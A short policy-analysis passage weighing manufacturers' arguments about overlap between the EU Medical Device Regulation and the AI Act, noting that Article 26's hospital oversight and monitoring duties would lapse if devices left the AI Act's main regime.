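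The manufacturers have the better argument on testing before sale, where the two laws overlap a good deal, but a weaker one on oversight in hospitals. The Medical Device Regulation deals mainly with manufacturers and has no close equivalent of Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers and monitor the software. Moving devices out of the AI Act's main regime would remove those duties unless the revised device rules replaced them.
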